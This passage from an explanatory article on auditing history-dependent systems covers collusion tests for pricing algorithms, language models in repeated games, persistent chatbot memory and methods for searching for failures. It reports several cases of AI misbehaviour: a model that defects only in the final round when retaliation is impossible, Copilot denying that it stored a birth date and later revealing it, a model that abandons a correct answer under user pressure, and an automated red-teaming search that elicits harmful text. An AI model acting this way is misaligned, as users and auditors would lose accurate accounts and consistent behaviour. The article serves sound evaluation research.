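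Querying every state quickly becomes impractical as memory grows. With fifteen possible prices, there are 50,625 states if each of the two firms remembers two periods instead of one. The auditor also has to query each state repeatedly if the policy chooses partly at random, and a policy that keeps learning may have changed by the time the auditor finishes.

### What a firm's own records can show

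Some audits need no access to the algorithm. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that uses one firm's records of the prices it charged, the demand at those prices, and the probability its algorithm gave to each possible price. The test estimates calibrated regret, which is how much more the firm could have earned by consistently replacing each price it used with some other price.

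This calculation holds the rival's price in each round at its recorded value. In the example above, a firm at the high price earned 3 and could have earned 5 by undercutting, so its regret is 2 per round. The calculation leaves out the price war that might have followed. The audit can therefore flag a high price that a threat sustains, even though the threat never appears in the records. It can't determine whether there was a threat, because it gives identical records the same verdict whether or not there was one.

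The 2024 test estimates what other prices would have earned, so it requires the algorithm to try every price with some probability. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement by assuming the highest regret that the data allow for prices the firm never tried. Random variation in prices also helps auditors because it makes price cuts part of ordinary play, so a rival's reactions to them appear in the logs.

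A firm that passes the audit has shown that its prices were close to the most profitable response to the market it faced, given some cost that the auditor considers plausible. This result covers only one run of the algorithm, which might still punish price cuts in a market where the firm's rival behaved differently.

An audit can miss collusion if the auditor doesn't know the sellers' costs. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 in competition and 0.60 and 0.66 if they colluded. An auditor who doesn't know the first seller's cost might accept 0.60 as the competitive price of a seller with higher costs. The same problem appears in the 2025 paper, with Q-learning algorithms that charged more than the competitive price. Their estimated regret was high when the auditor allowed only a narrow range of costs around the true one,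 but low when the range extended far above it.

Hartline and colleagues prefer records to experiments because simulated inputs can cover only a tiny share of what a pricing algorithm might encounter. They also warn that a firm could hide collusion from a test, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal. An auditor can query all 225 states, which answers the first objection. The second still applies because the auditor has to verify that the firm uses the policy it submitted.

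### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a partner scripted to defect in the first round and cooperate in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When they told it that the other player could make mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3.

The first result looks like grim trigger but also fits win-stay-lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. When the partner defects, win-stay-lose-shift earns 0 and switches to defecting. It then earns 5 in every round against a cooperating partner, so it keeps defecting. A second forced defection by the partner would distinguish the two strategies. Both players would earn 1 point in that round, after which win-stay-lose-shift would return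 to cooperation and grim trigger would keep defecting.

GPT-4 may have been exploiting its partner rather than punishing it. Defecting against a partner who always cooperates earns the most points. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round.

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) used opponents that cooperated at random with different probabilities. A random opponent produces many histories without a script, but a particular history can take many games to appear. If the opponent cooperates half the time, the six moves in the table above come up in one game in 64.

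Other studies assign strategies to models from records of ordinary play. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a classifier on games between simulated players using four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. The classifier was about 94% accurate when the simulated players made random errors 5% of the time. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models in the FAIRGAME test framework, and kept only classifications made with more than 90% confidence.

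High confidence does not resolve the ambiguity, because grim trigger is not among the four options and a record of unbroken mutual cooperation fits three of them. Huynh and colleagues recognise that short records can fit several strategies, so they added rules that label each record with every strategy it matches. The resulting shares depend on which partners a model faced. The paper is also inconsistent about Llama 3.1 405B. In its results, win-stay-lose-shift is the model's most common strategy, at 46.5%, but its conclusion describes the model as frequently defaulting to always defecting.

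*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a study of 25 models, has a similar problem. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated immediately after its partner cooperated and immediately after its partner defected. The rates were 92.8% and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Affonso describes as close to tit-for-tat, and 83.6% and 0.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, which Affonso calls a "grudge-holder" and compares to grim trigger.

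But tit-for-tat never cooperates immediately after a defection either, so a rate near zero doesn't indicate a grudge. The informative rounds are those in which the partner has just cooperated but defected earlier. Tit-for-tat always cooperates in these rounds and grim trigger never does. Affonso has published the round-by-round data, which include games against partners that defect, so anyone could calculate the cooperation rate in these rounds.

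The same study found a reaction that depends on the round number. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds of a ten-round game, and never in the tenth. The models knew how many rounds there would be, and a partner cannot retaliate after the last one. There is no sign of the change in records of the first nine rounds.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in games of up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open models on four games. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80.

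Five of the seven models cooperated in 100% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when they could see 80 rounds. As with the three players' identical records, an auditor can't tell from these games whether any of the five models would forgive a defection, punish it or ignore it, however many rounds the games contain.

For the trust game, another of the four, Liu and colleagues created the missing histories by keeping 80 rounds visible but replacing all except the two most recent with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way, so the content of the history, and not only its length, had lowered cooperation. The size of such effects also depends on other settings. In the game where reasoning made the most difference to Llama 3.3 70B, the model cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned before choosing and 100% when it didn't,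 with 80 rounds visible in both cases.

A tester who writes a defection into a model's history should also use the deployed system's format, because the format may itself change how much the model cooperates. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed models the same past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, cooperation differed by up to 6.2 percentage points between formats. The differences for three other models, from 1.0 to 13.8 points, were not statistically significant with 30 games per format. Both copies received the same format, so their reactions to each other may have enlarged or reduced the effect.

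## Memory kept between sessions

A replay test requires control over the whole history. In many products, part of the history is kept in a store that the auditor can't fully see, reset or copy, such as a profile of the user, notes from old chats, an agent's files or the internal state of a robot's control program. A new chat then starts with this stored history, even though the conversation itself is empty. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, even a temporary chat with personalisation turned off may use information from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

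### Writing to memory and reading from it

Stored memory affects a reply in two steps. The system first writes some record W(h) of the earlier sessions h, and later reads that record along with the new message m. In a new chat, the reply distribution is therefore

K(r | m, h) = F(r | A(m, W(h)))

Either step can go wrong. If two histories leave identical records, later replies have the same distribution, however different the histories were.

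*PersistBench* (2026) tests only the reading step. The tester supplies a list of memories about a user and places it before the new question. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the writing step by inspecting what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored. When the agents stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information. An auditor who supplied an accurate list of memories would miss this error.

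The writing step also affects how many independent observations the auditor has. Suppose a product saves a user's false claim in half of all accounts, and the assistant repeats the claim in every chat on those accounts and in no others. The average repetition rate across accounts is 50%, but 100 new chats in one account will contain either 0 or 100 repetitions. The auditor needs to test many accounts because chats that share a memory are not independent. Test chats may also add to the memory, so later chats start from a different state. ChatGPT's personalised temporary chats avoid this problem because they can read existing memories but don't create or update any.

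### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can do | Test it permits | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Hold chats and read whatever memory the product displays | Give separate accounts different pasts, then send them the same message | What the product has stored |
| Account reset | Also delete chats and memories | Compare an account before and after deletion | Whether the deletion was complete |
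| Export and import | Also copy the memory as text, edit it and load it into another account | An approximate replay test with one memory changed | Whether the import kept everything |
| Full snapshot | Save, edit and restore the complete stored state | An exact replay test in which only the memory differs | Which memories ordinary use would produce |

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested what the first two levels can reveal, using free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal details that a model would be unlikely to guess, and mentioned the details in ordinary chats. They then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. Asking about each detail separately recovered, on average, 21 percentage points more of the details than the products displayed, and 19 points more than the question "What do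 you remember about me?". Copilot even denied storing a birth date when asked directly, but revealed it in response to another prompt. Questions like these can therefore show that a product has stored a detail, but they can't rule it out.

Jarin and colleagues next deleted the saved memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the correct detail in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4% and Claude in 0.6%. Gemini gave none, although it gave some details in response to other prompts. Low rates may include lucky guesses, which an auditor can estimate by asking the same questions from an account that never received the details. Slow deletion may explain some of the rest. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and it allows up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT has remembered from past chats after a user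 turns that feature off. A new account is therefore a safer starting point for a test than a reset one.

An auditor can use export and import to approximate a replay test, but the imported memory is not an exact copy. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains that users can ask Claude to write out its memories word for word. On import, Claude extracts key information from the text and stores it as new entries. Anthropic calls this feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes how to load whole chat histories from other services, a process that can take up to a day.

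To test the effect of editing a memory, the auditor can import two versions, identical except for one entry, into two new accounts. Comparing an edited import with the original account would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the import. Exporting the memory from both new accounts shows whether the difference survived and whether any others appeared.

A full snapshot of an agent's saved files removes most of the guesswork about what it kept from an earlier chat. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether a claim from one chat enters a personal agent's lasting memory and affects later chats. After the first chat, the test software copies the agent's saved files and compares them with a clean baseline to find where the agent stored the claim. It then clears the conversation, working notes, tool results and cache but keeps the user profile and memory, so the first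 chat can affect the next only through what the agent saved.

### When memory changes the action but not the choice

Exact copies also let an auditor change only the memory. If the system then behaves differently, memory affects its behaviour, but the system may still be using that memory badly. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) describes a test for robots, called the Counterfactual Memory Audit, that separates whether memory affects behaviour from whether the robot uses it well.

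In one of their simulated tasks, Put Back, a robot takes a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. By then both candidate trays are empty, so only memory can show which is correct. The audit has four steps:

1. Run two legitimate histories, one for each tray, and save the memory that each leaves.
2. Bring both histories to the same present, and check that the camera images, joint positions, instruction and clocks are identical.
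3. Give the robot's frozen control policy this present with each memory in turn, using the same random seed, and save its actions.
4. Score each action against both histories.

The scores measure, in order of increasing strictness, whether the action changes with the memory, whether the robot chooses the correct tray, whether its movement brings the block closer to that tray, and whether it chooses correctly with both memories and every random seed.

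The policy, Mem-0, had completed all 20 of its qualifying trials on Put Back. In the audit, swapping the memory changed its action in all 64 pairs of histories. It chose the correct tray in 72.9% of decisions, chose the wrong one in about 20%, and did not clearly choose either in about 7%. It was correct throughout in only 20 of the 64 pairs.

That last standard is demanding because a pair passes only if all six decisions are correct (two memories with three seeds each). If errors were independent, about 15% of pairs would pass (0.729⁶), or roughly 10 of the 64. Twice as many passed because the errors were concentrated at one of the four targets, where Mem-0 was correct 11.5% of the time, compared with at least 86.5% at each of the others.

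A second task, Swap, involves moving two identical blocks among three trays. The memory again changed the action in all 24 pairs, by slightly more on average than in Put Back (0.059 compared with 0.054). But the robot chose the same tray with both memories every time, so it was correct for exactly one history in each pair. A test that looked only for changed behaviour would have found memory use in all 24. A shopping assistant asked to repeat a customer's last order could fail in the same way by wording its reply differently for each customer but ordering the same item for all of them.

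An auditor who examines only the first response after a memory change can miss its effect. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the robot's memory during Put Back with one that pointed to a different tray. When they did this early, Mem-0's next actions favoured neither tray, but in all 24 continuations it later went to the tray its new memory pointed to.

On a physical two-armed robot, retrained versions of Mem-0 chose the correct tray in only 6 of 32 runs of Put Back. Changing the random seed altered the joint movements about nine times as much as swapping the memory did, so a single run in this setup is weak evidence about the effect of memory.

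These results apply to particular policies and tasks. Zhang and colleagues also constructed the ambiguous moments themselves, so the audit can't estimate how often a robot would depend on memory in ordinary work.

### Replaying altered records

An auditor who can't copy the stored state may still control what goes into it. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study agents that choose actions using a log of earlier results. They alter the log, let the system rebuild its memory from the altered version, and ask the same question again.

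Xu, Yang and colleagues prove that a simpler test, comparing the agent's choices with memory on and off, can't show how the agent uses its records. For any such agent and any finite list of test questions, a lookup table can store the agent's choice on each question with memory on and with memory off. The table then matches the agent on every question in both conditions, so it also matches the agent's accuracy, the quality of its choices and the difference that memory makes. By the equal-distribution argument, no test on these data can distinguish the table from the agent. However, the table doesn't use the records, so altering them can't change its choices.

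In the demonstration, turning memory on changed 37.2% of choices for both the agent and the table. Changing which action each record referred to changed 66.5% of the agent's choices and none of the table's.

Different alterations reveal different kinds of memory. Suppose three agents use a log that contains two scores each for actions A and B. The first agent adds up each action's scores and picks the action with the higher total. The second does the same but keeps only the latest two records. The third is a lookup table copied from the first. All three choose B when memory is off.

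| Records, oldest first | Adds all scores | Keeps the latest two | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: A 0.2, B 0.6, A 0.9, B 0.3 | A | A | A |
| Reordered: A 0.9, B 0.3, A 0.2, B 0.6 | A | B | A |
| Scores exchanged: A 0.6, B 0.2, A 0.3, B 0.9 | B | B | A |

The three systems agree on the original records and with no memory, but each responds differently to the two alterations.

The first agent's indifference to order follows from arithmetic. Suppose a system's stored state is

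S = s₀ + Σ φ(action, score)

where s₀ is the starting state and φ converts each record into numbers without regard to its position. Reordering intact records rearranges the terms but leaves the sum unchanged. In the example, A's total is 1.1 in either order. The stored state is identical, so every later choice has the same distribution.

If a system's choices reliably change after reordering, the system therefore does more than sum its records. Finding no change proves less, because the lookup table's choices don't change either. An order-sensitive system can also show no change if reordering alters its stored state too little to affect any of the choices tested. Xu, Yang and colleagues missed one order-sensitive system for this reason in a blind trial of the method.

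A system can become sensitive to the order of its stored records without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained five pairs of small neural networks to pick the action with the highest total. One network in each pair summed the records, and the other processed them in sequence. The two networks in each pair made the same choices as each other on the original records and with an empty memory. Reordering the records changed none of the summing networks' choices, but it changed between 54% and 80% of the choices made by the five sequential networks.

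They also gave GPT-6 Astra 24 records of earlier results and asked it to choose among four ways of collecting data. Reassigning the scores changed about 81% of its choices, while reordering intact records changed none. But when they put a small store between the log and the model, loading the same records in a different order changed about 57% of choices. The store held 16 records and dropped the oldest when full, so the order of arrival determined which records remained. The average quality of the choices fell only from 0.673 to 0.668, so an auditor who monitored only quality would hardly have noticed the change.

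The method requires records that list the action, score and position separately, and every test used a fixed menu of at most 96 options. Ordinary conversation is harder to alter cleanly, because rearranging two remarks often changes their meaning as well as their order.

### What a personal memory has learned

Exchanging scores also helps show what a system has learned about a particular person. A memory may improve predictions of someone's ratings only because it records that the person is generous or harsh. Suppose each person's average rating is either 2 or 4, and each item scores half a point above or below that average. Always guessing 3 gives an average error of 1 point. Guessing the person's average halves the error to 0.5 without knowing which items the person prefers.

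Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, separated these two kinds of learning. Two fairly small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4, predicted ratings from 1 to 5 for 200 people in a study of coats and 200 in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Each person had 24 past ratings. Gupta compared five views of this evidence: no history, the full history, a memory that the program Mem0 had extracted from it, the history with the person's ratings shuffled among the items, and a statistical formula (ridge regression) that used the full history. The table gives the average error in points:

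| Evidence | Coats, Qwen | Coats, Phi | Films, Qwen | Films, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.694 | 1.236 | 1.029 | 0.986 |
| Full history | 1.074 | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Extracted memory | 1.158 | 1.059 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shuffled ratings | 1.218 | 1.115 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| Formula, no language model | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.845 | 0.845 |

With the extracted memory, Qwen's error on coats fell by 0.536 (first and third rows), but much of that gain only corrects a poor starting point. Without a history, Qwen did worse than guessing 3 for every coat, which gives an error of 1.236. Shuffled ratings also brought most of the improvement, although they no longer show which coats the person liked.

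Pairing each coat with its correct rating helped. Shuffling the ratings raised the error by 0.144 for Qwen and 0.205 for Phi, more than chance would explain. For films, the increases were 0.020 and 0.029, which could be due to chance. Both models did worse with the extracted memory than with the original 24 ratings, so the system lost useful information when writing or reading the memory. The formula did better than the language models with the full history in three of the four cases and about as well in the fourth.

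Gupta tested one memory program with short lists of ratings. The models received every stored entry, so the results don't show how well a product finds the right memory among many. The models did better when ratings were paired with the correct items, but this doesn't prove that they learned personal taste, because some coats may appeal to almost everyone. Shuffling the ratings works as a control here because any rating can go with any item, but free text needs a different control because shuffling the facts in a conversation would often produce nonsense.

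### Checking a companion's statements about itself

An operator with logs and source code can check whether a system's memory works as designed. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, did this for Lita, a Japanese-speaking companion chatbot that they built and ran for about a month with nine colleagues. They checked Lita's statements about itself against the colleagues' ratings, the record of everything Lita had written to memory, and the code, and labelled each statement as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

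Lita had three kinds of long-term memory: facts about each user, observations about each user's habits, and notes on how Lita itself was changing. The first worked, and all 253 facts survived. For the other two, the software was supposed to recognise repeated entries and raise their confidence values. It treated two entries as similar if they shared at least three words, and it split text into words at spaces. Japanese text doesn't normally have spaces between words, so the test never found a match. Confidence stayed at its starting value for all 586 entries.

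When a store was full, the software was meant to discard the entry with the lowest confidence. But all the confidence values were equal, so it discarded the oldest entry instead. It lost 73.6% of the 402 observations about users, and it tended to lose a larger share for users who talked more. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative participant and 10 of 15 about the quietest.

The colleagues had no way to notice this. They could list what Lita currently remembered, but the list didn't show what Lita had lost. On average, they rated Lita's memory of past talks at 67% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%.

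The logs support Lita's claim that it remembered past talks. The transcripts support its description of itself as sensitive to sound, since sound-related words appeared in 18.2% of the messages it initiated and 3.5% of the users' messages. Whether conversations were changing Lita, as it claimed, is partly unresolved. The mechanism meant to consolidate such changes never ran, but the surviving notes still entered Lita's prompts and could have influenced it. Only one of the nine colleagues agreed that conversations were changing Lita.

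Ikeda and Ishikawa also ran a repaired similarity test on Lita's 184 notes about itself. A language model acting as judge merged 25.5% of them, but two people who applied the same criterion to a sample of pairs agreed barely more often than chance. The notes also came from the faulty system, and in a working system, merged notes would have changed later prompts and therefore later notes.

The study covers one chatbot, one model and one language, and the anonymous ratings can't be matched to what Lita had stored about each person. Logs and code also can't show how much a memory affects replies, because a store may have a large influence or none, whether or not it works correctly. To measure this effect, the operator would have to swap the stored entries and compare Lita's replies to the same message.

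## Which histories to test, and what a clean result proves

An auditor with enough access can test any given history, but there are too many to test them all. If users send 50 kinds of message, the nine messages before the tenth can form 50⁹ sequences, or about 2 quadrillion, without counting variation in the system's replies. The auditor has to choose a few thousand of these and decide what to conclude if none of them produces a failure.

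### Covering pairs and triples of messages

Suppose a failure requires a threat at turn 2 and a refund request at turn 6. An auditor who doesn't know this wants to try every pair of message kinds at those two turns. With 50 kinds there are 2,500 pairs, and each history contains only one, so the auditor needs at least 2,500 histories. Covering every triple of kinds at three given turns takes at least 125,000.

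Nine turns contain 36 pairs of positions, but the auditor doesn't need 36 times as many histories, because each history covers one combination at every pair of positions. A covering design is a list of histories that together contain every combination at every pair (or triple) of positions. To build one, number the kinds of message from 0 to 49. Then, for every choice of two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 52, write a history in which the message at turn t has the number

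(a + b × t) mod 53

where "mod 53" means the remainder after dividing by 53. The numbers 50, 51 and 52 don't stand for any kind, so the auditor can use any message there. Because 53 is prime, there is exactly one choice of a and b that puts two given kinds at two given turns. The design therefore covers every pair with 53² = 2,809 histories, only 12% more than the minimum. Adding a term c × t² covers every triple with 148,877.

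If only the order of the two messages matters, not their exact positions, the minimum number of histories is much lower. A history of nine messages contains 36 ordered pairs, so 70 histories could in principle be enough.

A design for pairs can easily miss a failure that requires three messages. For any three turns, its 2,809 histories include at most 2.2% of the 125,000 possible combinations of three messages. It can also miss a failure that requires only two messages, because another message in the same history, such as an apology, may prevent the failure.

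A failure that only sometimes follows its trigger takes more runs to detect. If it follows the trigger 20% of the time, a single run of a history containing that trigger will miss it 80% of the time. Running each history 14 times raises the chance of detection to 95%, but takes 39,326 conversations. The design also does not control the system's own replies or the exact wording of each message.

### When finite testing can be complete

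Many histories have the same effect. Two histories are equivalent if the system's replies to any later sequence of messages have the same distribution after both. For the support bot, which flags customers who threaten to leave, all histories without a threat are equivalent, and so are all histories with one. The bot therefore needs only two internal states, even though the number of possible histories is unlimited.

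For deterministic machines with finitely many states, there is a limit on how long a test must be to reveal a difference. Saranakomana (1975), in *Experiments with Finite State Machines*, proves it by sorting a machine's N states into groups:

1. Put two states in the same group if they give the same reply to every single message.
2. Split any group whose states give different replies to some sequence of two messages, then three, and so on.
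3. Stop when a step splits nothing, because no later step will split anything either.

If the states are not all equivalent, the first step creates at least two groups, and each later step adds at least one more until the grouping stops changing. N states can't form more than N groups, so sequences of N − 1 messages are long enough to separate any two states that aren't equivalent.

Two machines with n and m states can be treated as one machine with n + m states. If the two behave differently, some sequence of at most n + m − 1 messages reveals the difference. This bound goes back to Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). *Remarks on separating words* (2011) gives a bound of n + m − 2 for machines that also show an output before the first message.

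The support bot has two states and a memoryless bot has one, so an auditor can tell them apart with two messages, a threat followed by a question about the price. A bot that lowers its prices only after the third threat has four states, and the auditor needs four messages. With 50 kinds of message, there are 6.25 million four-message sequences.

A complete test suite is a finite set of tests that only a correct system can pass. One standard way to build one is the W-method, which Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe. The auditor starts from a specification of how the system should behave and estimates how many extra states, k, the real system might have. The tests combine three parts:

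1. a sequence of messages that brings the system to each state in the specification
2. every possible sequence of up to k + 1 further messages
3. messages that tell the specification's states apart

If the system passes and has at most k extra states, it follows the specification in every conversation, however long. For the two-state support bot, a threat reaches the flagged state and a price question distinguishes the two states. With no extra states, about 100 conversations of at most three messages are enough. Allowing one extra state takes about 5,000, and each further state multiplies the number by 50. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the general rule that the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs raised to the power k + 1.

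No finite test suite is complete without some assumption of this kind. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that a system can behave correctly for as long as the longest test and then change. If the longest test has ten messages, a faulty version of a two-state bot can do this by counting turns, using at most 22 states. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) proves more generally that any fixed test suite becomes incomplete if the tested machine is allowed enough states.

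Moore also proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, a different machine exists that would have given the same results. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) concludes that the next output of any black box could be a complete surprise. That is logically correct, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely a surprise is. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) notes that the theorem doesn't challenge the methods experimental physicists use.

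### How language models strain the assumptions

The W-method assumes a bound on the number of states, a reliable reset and no randomness. Language models strain all three.

A model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, and each could in principle act as a separate state. Many of these inputs probably have nearly the same effect, but an auditor can't assume that only a few extra states remain. Vaandrager and Melse consider a small bound on extra states unrealistic even for ordinary software, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states.

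Vaandrager and Melse instead propose assuming that every state is within k messages of a situation the auditor already knows how to create. This allows far more states for the same number of tests. For example, if there are 50 kinds of message, a system that remembers only the kind of the last message can have about 50 states. If the auditor assumed only a limit on the number of states, a complete comparison with a memoryless system would take on the order of 50⁵⁰ conversations. But a single message can bring the system to any of these states, so the 2,500 possible two-message conversations are enough. Vaandrager and Melse prove that several standard methods, including the W-method, already cover this larger class of systems.

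Knowledge of the software can justify such an assumption. Suppose the auditor confirms that an application sends the model only the last two turns and the current message, and that its replies are deterministic. If the application replies like a memoryless system in all 125,000 possible three-message conversations, it will do so in longer ones too, because the model will receive only inputs already covered by those tests.

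The assumption fails for a system that works like a combination lock, an example Moore introduced. If a particular series of five messages triggers a failure and every other series has no effect, the auditor may have to try 312.5 million series to find it.

The reset can fail too. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* notes that some systems need a person to reset them, and that splitting a long test into shorter ones may hide faults that involve extra states. If a model receives its whole history as text, sending a new text is enough to reset it. A new chat doesn't reset a product with stored memory, and even deleting the memory may not be enough, as Jarin and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

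Because a system's replies can vary between runs, one correct reply doesn't rule out failures after the same history. If the system fails 1% of the time after that history, an auditor needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Running all 2,500 two-message conversations 299 times each takes about 750,000 runs. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to some machines that are nondeterministic or have numerical weights. Their method compares exact outputs, but an auditor of a language model can usually only estimate probabilities from samples.

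### Testing which histories a summary may merge

An auditor who thinks certain histories are equivalent can save effort by testing only one of them, but should first check that they are equivalent. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Active Neural Matter*, check this by proposing a short description of the history and comparing a model's behaviour after different histories that fit it. The model always receives the full history.

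In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, managed the release of a program. It could release the program only if a unit test and an integration test had both passed for the current version. In every history, both tests were recorded as passed, but one of the passes was for an old version. The model therefore had to rerun that test and then decide what to do with the result.

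Chen and Yu wrote eight histories that differed in which test was out of date and in how the records were labelled and ordered. For each history, they ran 64 trials in which the repeated test passed and 64 in which it failed. They then estimated the total variation distance between the model's sequences of actions after different histories. They rejected a description if the distance was reliably above 0.15, supported it if the distance was reliably below 0.15, and otherwise left the question unresolved.

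The description "both tests have passed" fits all eight histories. The model's behaviour contradicted it in 32 of 56 comparisons, all between histories with different tests out of date. A description that also recorded the version was not contradicted in any of its 24 comparisons. Using the entire history as the description would have merged no histories, so there would have been nothing to compare and no simplification.

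The answer depends on which part of the behaviour matters. When Chen and Yu looked only at the model's final action, such as releasing or withholding the program, "both tests have passed" was adequate in all 56 comparisons. The model ran different tests but ended with the same decision.

Treating two histories as equivalent when they lead to different reply distributions causes a measurable prediction error. If the distributions are a distance D apart, any single prediction for both must be at least D/2 away from one of them. In the rejected comparisons, D was at least 0.71, so a prediction based only on "both tests have passed" would be off by at least 0.35 for one of the histories.

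Test results support a description only for the histories tested. In another experiment, the same model had to match sensor readings to the people who had requested them. A description that recorded which sensor belonged to which person passed all four comparisons in the first set of histories. In a second set, it passed 21 of 24 comparisons, and the other three were unresolved. All three involved the same history, after which the model gave the correct reading in only 21 of 64 calls. Changing either the request labels or the order of the requests raised this to 64 of 64. The description passed all 112 comparisons in a third set, so an auditor who had used only the first and third sets would have seen no sign of the problem.

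The release experiment is also an easy case, because the instructions told the model that the version mattered. In a new product, the auditor may not know which distinctions to test.

### Searching for failures adaptively

An auditor can use the system's replies to decide what to try next, instead of choosing histories in advance. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. The searching model writes one or two user messages, the target model replies, and an automatic grader checks whether the target showed a specified behaviour. Training then makes successful messages more likely. The searching model also writes down a strategy before each message, which helped it explore more possibilities.

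They tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 on three kinds of failure: abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, ignoring a preference the user mentioned earlier, and producing harmful text. The search took a few thousand queries for each task.

| Failure | Tests that don't adapt, range across models | Adaptive search, average |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 0% to 20.6% | 45% |
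| Ignores an earlier preference | 5% to 40% | 19% |
| Produces harmful text | 1.7% to 6.8% | 77% |

For the first two tasks, the non-adaptive tests are fixed conversations from published benchmarks. For harmful text, they are messages the searching model wrote before training. The adaptive search has two versions, one that writes a single message and one that writes two, and its averages use the better version for each target model.

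In the study by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, four of the five models failed at most 1.4% of the fixed tests on the first task. This fits the paper's summary that fixed tests found few or no failures, but the results on the second task do not. There, three models failed 35% to 40% of the fixed tests, a higher rate than the adaptive search achieved against them. The second task's benchmark had only 20 cases, so its rates are imprecise.

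In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly said that Novak Djokovic won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open. The searching model objected without naming another player, and Qwen3-8B kept its answer. The searching model then insisted that the official website named Alexander Zverev, and Qwen3-8B apologised and agreed. The earlier objection may have contributed, or the second message may have been enough by itself. Replaying the second message without the earlier objection would help to tell which.

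The training changes how often each history occurs to cause as many failures as possible, so these percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. If the searching model succeeds in 45% of its conversations but only one user in 1,000 writes similar messages, those messages cause failures in about 0.045% of ordinary conversations. The 45% shows that the failure exists and is easy to find for someone who looks for it.

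An unsuccessful search proves much less. The searching model tends to repeat one pattern that works, such as claiming that the assistant has just contradicted itself, instead of finding others. Training several searchers on different examples produced more variety. In a separate test on one target model, the success rate fell as the number of messages the searcher wrote rose from one to three. Huang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer conversations make it harder to work out which message led to the success. A behaviour that requires an exact series of messages, like a combination lock, would be even harder to find, because the search gets no sign of progress until the whole series is correct.

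### What zero failures prove

Suppose an auditor samples 3,000 independent conversations from ordinary use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For n conversations, it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 3,000 conversations fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, because a system with a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. That bound isn't very reassuring for a large product, since a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million conversations. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

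The bound applies only to the distribution of histories that the auditor sampled from. Suppose a history occurs once in 10,000 conversations and always causes a failure. The sample has a 74% chance of missing it. If a campaign later leads many users to produce that history, the failure rate could rise far above 0.1% without any change to the system.

An auditor who can bound how much usage will change can still bound the future failure rate. If no kind of conversation becomes more than five times as common, the failure rate can't rise more than fivefold, so the upper bound becomes 0.5%. This bound doesn't cover histories that never occurred in the original use, such as those that require a forced defection.

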